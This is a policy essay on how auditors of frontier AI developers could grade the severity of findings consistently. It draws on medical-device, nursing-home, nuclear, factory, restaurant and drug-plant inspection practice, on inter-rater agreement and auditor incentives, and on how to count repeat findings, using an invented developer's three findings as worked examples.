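Suppose that an annual audit of the imaginary developer produces three findings.

In the first case, the framework requires the head of safety to sign a memo reviewing each model's test results before release. For one model, the memo is complete and emails show that she read it and approved the release, but she never signed it.

The second is the skipped cyberattack test, except that in this version the company also released the model to customers in March, before anyone had run the test.

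The third concerns incident reports. In its framework, the company promises to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It reported two incidents several weeks late, and the previous year's audit recorded the same failure. The company still has no written procedure for deciding what to report or who should report it.

| Finding | Starting value | Repeat | Missing procedure | Release | Grade |
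|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned memo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Skipped test, model released | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late incident reports | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The memo is easy to grade because the emails show that someone reviewed and approved the release. GHTF gives the same grade in a similar example, where a company has no record of one quarterly management meeting. Without the emails, the auditor could not tell whether anyone had approved the release, so the finding would be about a missing decision and would start at 3.

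GHTF gives an example close to the skipped test, in which a manufacturer shipped a product to five customers without evidence of the design validation that its own procedure required. A first failure with a direct effect scores 3, and releasing the product added 1, for a grade of 4. If the developer had kept its model in-house, as in the original story, the grade would have been 3.

Both numbers are open to argument. The company had itself promised to run the test, and GHTF treats self-imposed duties differently depending on whether safety is at stake. In one of its examples, a company skips a yearly recheck of its molding process. The standard does not require the recheck, and nothing about the process has changed, so the failure is indirect. In another, a company skips the quarterly radiation-dose checks for its sterilization process, and the failure is direct because the checks assure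 sterility. The cyberattack test looks more like the dose checks. But a developer releasing a small update to a model it had already tested would say the molding recheck is the better comparison, and if the auditor agreed, the starting value would drop from 3 to 1.

Whether to add the point for release depends on whether an untested model counts as nonconforming. GHTF's validation example suggests that it does. An auditor who wanted proof of a defect could leave the point out, because the model did badly at cyberattacks in the April test. GHTF also drops the point when a company releases a product under a documented exception with adequate technical and scientific justification. That seems reasonable for AI too, as long as the company wrote the justification before the release.

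The late reports get the top grade of 5 (3 + 1 + 1). Incident reporting counts as direct in MDSAP's example, in which a company tells Canada and the United States about an injury but never considers telling Australia. The missing-procedure point can apply even if a company has a general reporting procedure, as long as the procedure omits a jurisdiction entirely and the company fails to meet that jurisdiction's rules. A developer with a good procedure for another state but none for Illinois would get no credit for that procedure.

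### The nursing-home grid

Inspectors of US nursing homes grade each deficiency by its effect on residents and by how far it extends. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, revised its guidance this year. CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) announced the changes in January, with an effective date of 30 March. The chapter that CMS then issued, CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026), took effect on 26 June. It contains this grid:

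| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Immediate jeopardy to health or safety | J | K | L |
| 3. Actual harm that is not immediate jeopardy | G | H | I |
| 2. No actual harm, potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| 1. No actual harm, potential for minimal harm | A | B | C |

Inspectors start with the top row and work down until a level fits. To find immediate jeopardy, they must establish that the home broke a federal requirement, that serious injury, harm, impairment or death has resulted or is likely to, and that the home must act immediately to stop it from happening or happening again. The top row can therefore apply before any harm has occurred, while the row below it requires actual harm. The manual's written definition of level 2 is muddled because it mentions both the potential for "no more than minimal" harm and the potential for more,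 so the heading in the grid is a better guide.

The next step is to grade scope. A deficiency is isolated if it affects very few residents, involves very few staff or happens only occasionally. It is a pattern if it goes beyond that, or if the same resident suffers it repeatedly. It is widespread if it is pervasive in the home, or if it reflects a systemic failure that could affect a large portion of the residents. When the evidence is mixed, the row is generally based on the most severe example and the column on that example's scope. If one resident suffered actual harm and many others faced a lesser risk, the letter is G.

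The letters A to L are only an approximate ranking. CMS marks F as substandard quality of care but not G, so a risk to everyone in the home can receive that label when actual harm to one resident does not. An AI auditor might well want a similar label for a lapse that exposes millions of users but hasn't yet harmed any of them.

On this grid the unsigned memo is an A. The review took place, and one missing signature had little potential to hurt anyone.

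The skipped test is harder to grade. It belongs at level 2 because nobody was harmed and an inspector could not show, from what people knew in March, that serious harm was likely. CMS describes scope as reflecting the number of residents actually or potentially affected, and every customer was using the untested model. F is therefore a better grade than D, although the scope could be called isolated because one team missed one test.

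The late reports are also at level 2, assuming the delay hurt nobody. Two late reports make a pattern, so the letter is E. An inspector could argue that it should be F because a company without a procedure will be late with every incident. If the delay had kept other people from protecting themselves and some had been harmed, the letter would be G or H.

The two rules agree about the memo but rank the other two findings in opposite orders. The device formula puts the late reports above the skipped test, 5 to 4, because it gives points for a repeat and for a missing procedure. The grid puts the skipped test higher because more people faced the risk. It does not count last year's audit, and a missing procedure affects the letter only by widening the scope. The formula is better for finding companies whose management does not learn. The grid is more useful for deciding which problem could hurt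 the most people, and that is closer to what most readers will expect a severity grade to mean. An auditor can record the repeat separately and raise the grade or the consequence because of it.

The grid also has a flaw that matters more for AI than for nursing homes. Inspectors need evidence that serious harm is likely before they can use the top row, and the skipped test was the company's way to get it. A developer that runs the test, gets an alarming score and releases the model anyway could get an L, while one that releases the same model untested gets an F because nobody can show that harm was likely. An AI rule has to close this gap. If a company failed in a duty to find out whether its model was dangerous, the auditor should grade the finding as if the result could have been bad, unless earlier evidence, such as the scores of a very similar model, made that implausible.

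### An ordered list of rules

Auditors can also grade a finding with a list of rules in order of priority, where the first rule that fits the facts decides the grade. CEDAR-42001, Surve and colleagues' June 2026 method for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, has 26 such rules.

The assessor works through 159 questions, each covering one obligation in the standard. For each question, they record the evidence, how far the organization meets the requirement, and how fully and widely it has put the practice in place. They also note four facts about severity: the possible physical impact, whether the practice is critical to safety or security, whether the failure is systemic, and whether it is a repeat. Software then checks the 26 rules in order, returns one of five results (conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity or not assessed), and records which rule produced it.

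A much shorter invented list works the same way:

1. If there is too little evidence to judge, record "not assessed".
2. If the company missed a safety-critical requirement, the nonconformity is major.
3. If the company missed any other requirement and the failure is systemic, it is major.
4. If the company missed any other requirement, it is minor.
5. Otherwise, record conformity.

The unsigned memo matches none of the first three rules, so it is minor under rule 4. The skipped test is major under rule 2, and the late reports are major under rule 2 or 3, depending on whether incident reporting is safety-critical. The list does not rank these two findings against each other, but a reader can see from the rule number why each one got its grade. Small faults also cannot add up to a higher grade, as they do in the device formula, unless a rule covers the combination. In CEDAR-42001, a repeat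 raises the grade only in combinations that the rulebook names.

The order of the rules can change a finding's grade. If rule 1 came last in the invented list, a company that withheld its records could be recorded as conforming, because rules 2 to 4 apply only when the auditor has evidence that the company missed a requirement.

There is little evidence yet on how well the 26 rules work. Surve and colleagues invented a fleet audit that produced eight minor and seven major nonconformities, but it used only nine of the rules, so it didn't test the other 17. They also applied the method to the Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023, in which a car stopped after a collision and then pulled over with a pedestrian still beneath it. The public record was enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions. Of those answers, 50 were nonconformities, which is about what one would expect, since accident reports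 mostly describe what went wrong.

The software always gives the same grade for the same inputs. But the assessor makes the hard judgments before entering them, including whether a practice is safety-critical. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that different assessors would enter the same inputs.

### Nuclear colors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has the most exact of these rules. In the oversight process it introduced in 2000, inspectors give a finding a color according to how much the failure raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. Chapter 0609 of the NRC's inspection manual sets out the method.

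| Color | Increase in core damage probability per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

There is a parallel set of thresholds, each ten times lower, for the probability of a large early release of radioactive material.

Suppose a plant's normal chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, and that it would be 12 in 100,000 with a certain backup pump broken. The difference is 10 in 100,000. If the pump was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is a fifth of that, or 2 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. If the plant had repaired the pump after about a week, the increase would have been 2 in 1,000,000 and the finding white.

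This number combines most of what an auditor would want to know: how bad the outcome is, how long the failure lasted and what else could have prevented the damage. If two other pumps could have done the same job, the first pump's failure would hardly have raised the probability. The NRC can calculate this number because plants and regulators have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Engineers can also list the sequences of failures that lead to core damage, because the plant's design limits what can happen.

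AI auditors have neither the records nor the list. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute a lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technical change. They add that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrower systems than today's frontier models. Some researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, but Ziosi and colleagues still consider the use of established risk methods for frontier AI comparatively limited. Models also pose a difficulty that pumps do not, because people who want to misuse a model look for its weakest safeguard.

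To give the skipped test a color, an auditor would need at least three numbers: the chance that the model could do catastrophic damage in the wrong hands, the chance that someone tries during the year, and the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. Even if experts agreed that each is between 1% and 10%, multiplying them would give anything from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, which runs from the bottom of white to well into red on the NRC's scale. The auditor could defend white, yellow or red, and the developer would presumably argue for white.

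### Worst credible outcome or safeguards lost

An auditor without probability estimates can still grade a finding by the worst outcome that could credibly follow from it. The grade then doesn't depend on whether the problem happened to cause harm, and it gives weight to the worst disasters.

For a frontier model, almost any lapse could conceivably lead to catastrophe. For example, a head of safety who does not sign a memo might not read the next one, and a dangerous model might be released as a result. If the auditor accepts scenarios like this, nearly every finding gets the top grade, and the grades no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. If the auditor rejects them, the grade depends on what that auditor finds credible. Nursing-home inspectors avoid this problem by requiring serious harm to be likely, but AI auditors will rarely be able to show that it is.

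The alternative is to grade a failure by which safeguards it removed and which remained. An auditor can check this from records, such as whether the test ran, and whether the filter that blocks cyberattack requests was switched on and caught the attempts in the logs. The NRC works somewhat similarly where core damage calculations do not fit. For emergency planning, its inspectors consider whether the plant lost a required function, such as alerting the public, or only weakened it.

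Counting safeguards has weaknesses. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but as much as 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both. AI safeguards may well fail together, for example when a filter is built on the same model it is supposed to check. A developer could also list a dozen weak safeguards so that the count never reaches zero. And the count alone does not distinguish losing the last defense against a cyberattack from losing the last defense against rude replies.

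The two approaches work better together, with the worst outcome deciding which requirements matter most and the safeguards deciding the grade. Before the audit, the auditor would mark each requirement that exists to prevent or contain catastrophic harm, perhaps using the Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The marking should not be left to the developer. The grades could then be:

- **Top:** the company lost a safeguard against catastrophic harm, and the auditor cannot confirm that another independent one was working.
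- **Middle:** the company lost such a safeguard but another was demonstrably working, or the failure is systemic even though the possible harm is smaller.
- **Lowest:** the company lost only a record of a safeguard that did its job, or the failure is isolated and the possible harm is limited.

This is a judgment about what auditors could apply now, and it has no track record. It does give sensible results for the three findings. The memo gets the lowest grade because the review happened. The skipped test gets the middle grade if logs from March show that an independent filter stopped cyberattack requests, and the top grade otherwise. The late reports get the middle grade if records show that the company's own response team contained both incidents, and the top grade otherwise. In the last two cases, the developer can avoid the top grade only by producing evidence, so it gains nothing by leaving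 safeguards untested or failing to keep logs.

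## Getting different auditors to give the same grade

Two auditors could apply that three-grade rule to the skipped cyberattack test and still disagree. One might accept the filter's logs as proof that a second safeguard was working and choose the middle grade. The other might notice a gap of several hours in the logs and choose the top grade. AI audits are too new to show how often this will happen. But restaurants, factories, nursing homes and drug plants have long inspection records, and the results there depend partly on who inspects, the time of day and who pays for the inspection.

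### Measuring agreement

The obvious test is to give two auditors the same written findings, have them grade separately and count the matches. That percentage is misleading when nearly all the findings are trivial. Suppose auditors A and B each grade the same 100 findings as minor or major:

| | B says minor | B says major |
|---|---|---|
| **A says minor** | 91 | 4 |
| **A says major** | 4 | 1 |

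The two auditors agree on 92 of 100 findings, only slightly more than chance would produce. Each graded 95 findings as minor and five as major, and two people who assigned grades in those proportions at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

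κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.16 is poor. As the table shows, kappa is low because the auditors agreed on only one of the nine findings that either of them called major. If each auditor had graded half of all the findings as major, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.84.

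When serious findings are rare, a few cases can also change kappa a lot. Had A and B agreed on three major findings instead of one, with each still giving five, kappa would have been 0.58. A yearly audit of one developer may produce fewer than 100 findings, so its kappa would be mostly noise. A better test would give auditors a prepared set of real and invented findings, with plenty of serious ones. For scales with three or more levels, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement of one level as smaller than a disagreement of two.

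A high kappa doesn't mean the grades are right, since two auditors who are lenient in the same way will agree. Kappa also covers only findings that somebody wrote down, so grading the same list twice won't reveal that one auditor would have missed a problem another would have caught. Most of the evidence from other industries is about what inspectors record, not how they grade it, so it bears on AI severity grades only indirectly.

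### Who inspects

Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) examined 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. The statewide average score was in the low 80s, but individual inspectors' averages ranged from 69 to 92. Some of that gap may come from the restaurants, because an inspector whose district has worse restaurants should give lower scores.

The same caution applies to a letter that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2024) sent to the FDA about its drug inspections in India and China. Sixteen inspectors made a combined total of more than 325 inspections in India and found problems every time. Two others made 24 inspections there in total and found none. Another inspector found no problems in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but found problems in almost half of their US inspections over the same period. The committee raised the possibility of bribery as well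 as differences in skill. It did not adjust for which plants each inspector visited, though differences between plants seem very unlikely to explain all of this.

Sending a second team to the same place is a better test. State agencies inspect US nursing homes using the lettered grid described earlier, and federal inspectors re-inspect a small sample within about two months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the repeat visits from 2002 to 2007 in its 2008 report *Nursing Homes*. In about 15% of them, federal inspectors found at least one deficiency involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy that the state team had not cited. The figure was 25% or more in nine states and zero in seven. The figures for single states are rough, because conditions can change in two months and small states had few repeat visits, but a home's record evidently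 depended on which state it was in.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. A single auditing company did all of them, checking working conditions against codes of conduct that the factories' customers had imposed. The analysis compares audits of the same factory with each other, and adjusts for the year, the size of the team and how many audits the factory had already had. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Several things moved that number:

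- A team with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.
- All-female teams recorded 6% more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.
- Each extra course in auditing skills taken by the best-trained member went with about 0.14 more violations.
- When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the team recorded 8% fewer than when the customer paid.

Each effect is small, but they multiply in the model. An all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the customer. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it more plausible that the teams themselves caused the differences. Nobody assigned the payer this way, so the 8% is weaker evidence of a causal effect. Nobody knows how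 many violations the factories really had either, so a higher count could in principle be nitpicking.

The effect of a returning inspector was larger in Florida's restaurants. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used records from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit. In a 2018 revision, they put the raw difference at 27%.

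These results favor rotating auditors, but rotation is harder for a frontier developer than for a restaurant. A newcomer may need months to learn how the company trains and releases its models. There are also few auditors to rotate. Brundage and colleagues name four specialized private evaluators as examples (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular), along with a small number of government agencies. A sensible compromise would be to keep some of the team from year to year but give the grading to someone new.

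### When they inspect

The time of an inspection should not affect its result. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) tested this in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, using 12,017 food-safety inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors in three states (Food Safety News, *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations*, 2018).

Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, so by the fourth they cited about 9% fewer than on the first. A supplementary analysis indicated that this decline was not simply due to inspectors leaving cleaner places until later. They also cited 5.07% fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

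Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation they had cited at the previous one, even though the two businesses were unrelated. They became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse since its last inspection, but not noticeably more lenient after visiting one that had improved. The journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, reports both patterns.

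Some schedules make a serious finding a burden for the person who records it. FDA's specialists in foreign drug inspections usually travel for three weeks at a time, with visits booked back to back. Eight of the 12 whom GAO interviewed complained that they had little flexibility to extend an inspection. An investigator who finds serious deficiencies at the first plant also has to write the report on that plant and send it for review before flying home, while still inspecting the other plants.

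An AI auditor who grades thirty findings in one afternoon could well drift in the same way. Two simple precautions are to give a second grader the findings in a different order, and to leave enough time in the contract to follow up a serious finding, because otherwise every major finding late in the audit is a personal inconvenience to the auditor.

### Who pays

The strongest evidence on auditor payment comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a randomized trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

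The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
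4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still used the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, the rate of false compliance was 23 percentage points, or 80%, lower. Plants under the new system also seem to have responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

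Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same season and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, but the old system had rewarded them for not doing it.

We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others, because a plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks achieve less if auditors can still attract customers with a reputation for leniency. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. An AI auditor's severity grade is also harder to check than a pollution reading, because an engineer can measure the smoke again, but no instrument can measure the severity of a skipped test.

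The Illinois Act fixes only part of this problem. It bars a developer from tying the auditor's pay to the results, but the developer still selects the auditor and can choose another the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to call a deviation immaterial even when the fee is fixed. To copy Gujarat, the state would have to assign auditors from a pool and pay them from a common fund. Random assignment may be impractical for now because there are so few qualified auditors, but it is practical to pay for independent checks on a sample of each auditor's work.

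### When someone else changes the grade

FDA's final inspection class can differ from the one its field staff recommended, partly because FDA considers the firm's response before settling on it. For years FDA kept the two classes in separate databases, so outsiders could compare them. According to Pink Sheet, a trade publication, congressional auditors did so in 2008 and found that the drug center had downgraded 53% of the foreign inspections recommended for Official Action to Voluntary Action. FDA staff who looked up a plant's history saw only the recommended class, not the final one.

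That 53% includes decisions made for very different reasons. A reviewer might lower the class because the firm had made convincing repairs, because the evidence was thin, or because the country needed the drug. In its 2024 letter, the House committee suspected that fear of worsening drug shortages had led to less Official Action after "for-cause" inspections, which FDA makes because it already suspects a problem. Of those the committee counted, 39.7% ended in Official Action in 2019 but only 17.8% in 2023. The committee asked FDA how often people who had not attended an inspection had downgraded its initial findings.

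In one such case, an FDA inspector visited the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai in May 2017 and reported that it had left failed quality tests out of its official records and entered passing results instead. He recommended a warning letter, but his superiors overruled him, according to Bloomberg's *How US drug regulator overruled inspector and let tainted pills from China*. In July 2018 the company's blood-pressure drug was recalled because it contained a possible carcinogen. A warning letter would probably have stopped FDA from approving new generics from that factory, but it would not necessarily have taken the existing pills off the market. The case is therefore better evidence of how a serious finding can disappear from the final result than of what a stricter grade would have prevented.

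### AI evaluators and their hidden settings

Frontier developers still do most of the publicly reported testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, to the organizations that ran and funded them. The developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators recur across companies, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

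The mapping covers only what the organizations disclose and doesn't measure leniency, so it isn't evidence that any evaluator has softened a result. But dependence on the party being examined was associated with milder reports in both Gujarat and the factory audits, and there is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be different. With so few evaluators, agreement between them is also less reassuring, since they may share methods, staff and funders.

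Technical choices can change a conclusion just as much, even when nobody has a motive to cheat. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the faults in their own attempt to audit five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models. They changed the wording, format or content of test questions and checked whether the scores moved as they should. Several faults produced numbers that looked perfectly publishable:

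- One benchmark presents pairs of sentences, one of which is more stereotyped. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. A score of 0.99 therefore looked like excellent fairness when the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
- A program that extracted answers from a model's replies could read only 44% of them, and counted the rest as wrong. Changes in format then seemed to affect the model when they were really affecting the program.
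- While repairing another fault, the researchers introduced a new one. The scorer looked for two particular words among the model's 50 likeliest next words, usually found neither, and fell back on a default answer. The model then appeared completely insensitive to changes in wording.

Another result was ambiguous even after the scoring was repaired. On a test of social bias, one model didn't change its answers when the researchers swapped the demographic group in the question. The model may have been perfectly fair, but it scored 34% on questions with three options, about what guessing would give, so the test may have measured nothing.

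Li and colleagues applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark. None qualified as confirmed evidence, partly because the team had not fully implemented two of the checks, which made it impossible for any combination to pass. The study used only 200 questions per benchmark, and it can't show how common these faults are elsewhere.

Agreement on the grade is not enough, because two auditors who receive the same faulty score of 0.99 will both record no problem, and their kappa will be perfect. If the cyberattack test at the imaginary developer had a scorer that could not recognize a successful attack, the April result would reassure both auditors. A second auditor should therefore rerun a sample of the important tests with separate code, or at least read the model's raw answers. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found, how it changed the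 numbers and whether they fixed it. Without that log, readers cannot tell whether a clean score came from a sound test or from one that nobody inspected.

### Remedies that auditors can use now

The easiest remedy is to give auditors written anchor examples, which are sample findings with an agreed grade and the reasons for it, like those that medical-device regulators attached to their points formula. The most useful examples come in pairs on either side of a boundary between grades, such as a skipped test with complete logs from an independent filter and the same skipped test with a gap in the logs. The auditors should agree on the examples before they see any audit evidence. There is little direct evidence that anchors improve agreement in this kind of work, but the device regulators' written instruction on thin procedures is an encouraging precedent. Better-trained teams also recorded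 more violations in factories, which could be because they were taught what to look for, though their courses may have covered much else.

Blind second grading should come next. The first auditor writes down the criterion, the evidence and the safeguards that still worked, then removes the grade. A colleague who has not met the developer grades the finding from that file. They record both grades before discussing them and keep both in the audit file. For a few dozen findings this takes perhaps a few days, which adds little to the cost of the audit. Regrading won't catch problems that the first auditor missed or left out, so the second auditor also needs to re-examine some of the records that produced no finding, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated a fifth of the readings.

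The obstacle to using a second auditor is access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators of frontier AI have so far worked without access to developers' live internal systems. In Illinois a developer may also forbid copying, so the second auditor might have to visit the premises. Auditors should negotiate the second auditor's access before signing the contract, because a developer has little reason to agree to it after a bad finding.

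A review board can help when the two graders still disagree, and it can compare grades across companies, which no single audit team can do. At the FDA, people who were not at the inspection softened a large share of the recommendations, and readers can't tell why from the final class alone. An AI review board should therefore publish the auditor's original grade, its own grade and the reason for any change. It should also leave promised repairs out of the severity grade and count them only when setting the consequence.

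Developers need a way to appeal, since auditors make mistakes and a public finding can be expensive. But a developer will appeal only against grades it considers too harsh. If appeals are the only route to a correction, every correction will lower a grade, and auditors will learn that leniency is safer. The body that hears appeals should also be able to raise grades, and should review a random sample of low grades that nobody contested. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal for documenting evaluations, would show readers some of this by asking evaluators to disclose who they are, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work.

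### Registering the auditors

Three new state laws deal with who may audit, or prepare to. All three had been enacted by late October 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. They are at very different stages of doing anything:

| Law | What it does | What it leaves to be done |
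|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, the law's term for outside AI auditors | The groups have to produce the standards |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits | The state has to run the register |
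| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill | Legislators would have to pass another law before any licence exists |

Of the three, only AB 1405 restricts who can sell an audit. It could also affect the Illinois audits, since several frontier developers are headquartered in California, but that will depend on how California applies it to audits done to comply with another state's law.

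A register can exclude people with no relevant skills, and it lets a regulator remove an auditor who falsifies a report. Gujarat already required its auditors to hold specified degrees and recertify every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw their certification for inaccurate reports. They still falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings, because the plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work.

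Besides requiring qualifications, California's working groups could require every registered auditor to grade the same set of test findings each year. They could also publish how closely auditors agree at each severity level and have someone repeat a sample of each auditor's real work. This would produce the first real data on whether AI auditors can grade consistently. The states should have that data before a developer's penalty depends on a grade, because auditors may agree on which findings are "minor" and on little else.

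## Findings that come back at the next audit

Suppose auditors return to the developer a year later and find another release memo that the head of safety read but never signed. This lapse is as harmless as the first one. But the company had promised to fix the problem, and it either never made the fix or made one that didn't work, and nobody there noticed before the auditors did.

A *repeat finding* is one that recurs after an earlier audit recorded the same failure or root cause. It is evidence that the earlier corrective action failed. Auditors depend on corrective action for every finding, including the serious ones, so a repeat deserves attention even when the lapse is minor. The memo finding should probably keep its low severity grade, since a higher one would suggest that somebody had released a model without a review. The auditor can instead record a second finding against the company's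 corrective action process.

A single repeat is weaker evidence if the company had many chances to fail. Say a developer writes 200 of these memos a year and used to leave 10% of them unsigned. It changes its procedure and the rate falls to 1%. The chance of at least one unsigned memo the next year is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An auditor who checks them all will probably record a repeat even though the developer has removed nine-tenths of the problem. Auditors should therefore report the number of failures and opportunities for both years.

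### Clause, symptom or cause

Before counting repeats, auditors have to decide what must match, how far back to look, and whether to compare one site or the whole company. These choices can change the result a lot. In this invented example, an audit of the developer's head office produces five findings:

| This year's finding | Closest earlier finding | Same clause | Same symptom | Same cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
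| Team skipped the cyberattack test; the access system doesn't check for results | Last year, head office: same test skipped on another model, same gap in the access system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team skipped the biological-weapons test; same gap in the access system | Last year's skipped cyberattack test | No | No | Yes |
| Team ran the cyberattack test on an outdated copy of the model | Last year's skipped cyberattack test | Yes | No | No |
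| Incident report late; a manager ignored the procedure | Two years ago, head office: report late because no procedure existed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor kept access after leaving; nobody told the security team | Last year, London office: same lapse, same reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same five findings give a repeat rate anywhere from 20% to 80%:

| What must match | Last audit, head office only | Last three years, whole company |
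|---|---|---|
| Clause | 40% | 80% |
| Symptom | 20% | 60% |
| Root cause | 40% | 60% |

In the first column, matching by clause and matching by cause both give 40%, but they count different findings. Matching by clause counts the test on the outdated copy and misses the biological-weapons test, although a better access system would have prevented only the second.

Root cause is therefore the best basis for judging whether a repair worked. But people can disagree about causes, while anyone can compare clause numbers, which may be why the medical-device formula uses sub-clauses. An auditor could judge the repair by root cause and also publish whether the old and new findings fall under the same clause, so readers can see where the two tests differ.

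For yearly AI audits, it seems reasonable to count a finding as a repeat if the same weakness was found anywhere in the company in the previous three years. A control that matters only at major launches may not come up every year, and a company that learns of a weakness in its London office should also look for it at head office.

### Repeated violations under OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplace safety, compares hazards to decide whether a violation is repeated. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors can cite an employer for a repeated violation if it was previously cited for the same or a substantially similar condition. An employer can break the same standard twice without repeating a violation. For example, one standard covers both safety shoes and hard hats, but failing to require the shoes and later failing to require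 the hats is not a repeat, because the hazards differ. Violations of two different standards can count as a repeat if the hazards are similar.

OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat even if the earlier one occurred at a different workplace. For the most severe violations in its "serious" category, it checks the employer's record nationwide, normally within the same industry code. It doesn't count citations from states that run their own safety programs. An AI rule with the same gap could treat the same lapse as a first offense in Illinois and again in another state.

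OSHA generally cites a violation as a repeat only within five years of the date when the earlier citation became final or the employer finished the repair, whichever is later. The period used to be three years. The National Safety Council says it changed early in the Obama administration, while JD Supra says the manual was revised in 2015. Both may be right, since OSHA usually announces a policy in a memorandum before it updates the manual. According to the council, only a second violation of exactly the same standard counted in OSHA's early years. Because the definition has widened in both ways, a rise in repeat citations over those decades would not by itself show that employers got worse.

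The five-year limit is a policy, not part of the legal definition. OSHA (1999) took the position that one substantially similar earlier violation is enough for a repeat citation, whenever and wherever it happened. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules OSHA Not Bound By Field Operations Manual's Look-Back Period* reports that in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a repeat citation against Triumph Construction although the earlier citations were more than four years old. The same history would probably not count in Oregon, where Oregon OSHA's *Penalty Criteria* limit the period to three years. Oregon also presumes that a second violation of an identical standard is a repeat, but lets the employer try to disprove it. Employers can contest similarity under the federal rules too, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (Deffebach and Kapoor, 2018) describes a July 2018 decision in which the federal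 review commission clarified how.

OSHA distinguishes repeat violations from failures to abate. A violation is a failure to abate if the employer never fixed the hazard, and a repeat if the employer fixed it and it came back. AI auditors should keep this distinction, because a fix that didn't last calls for a different response from one that nobody attempted.

### Drug plants and the missing repeat rate

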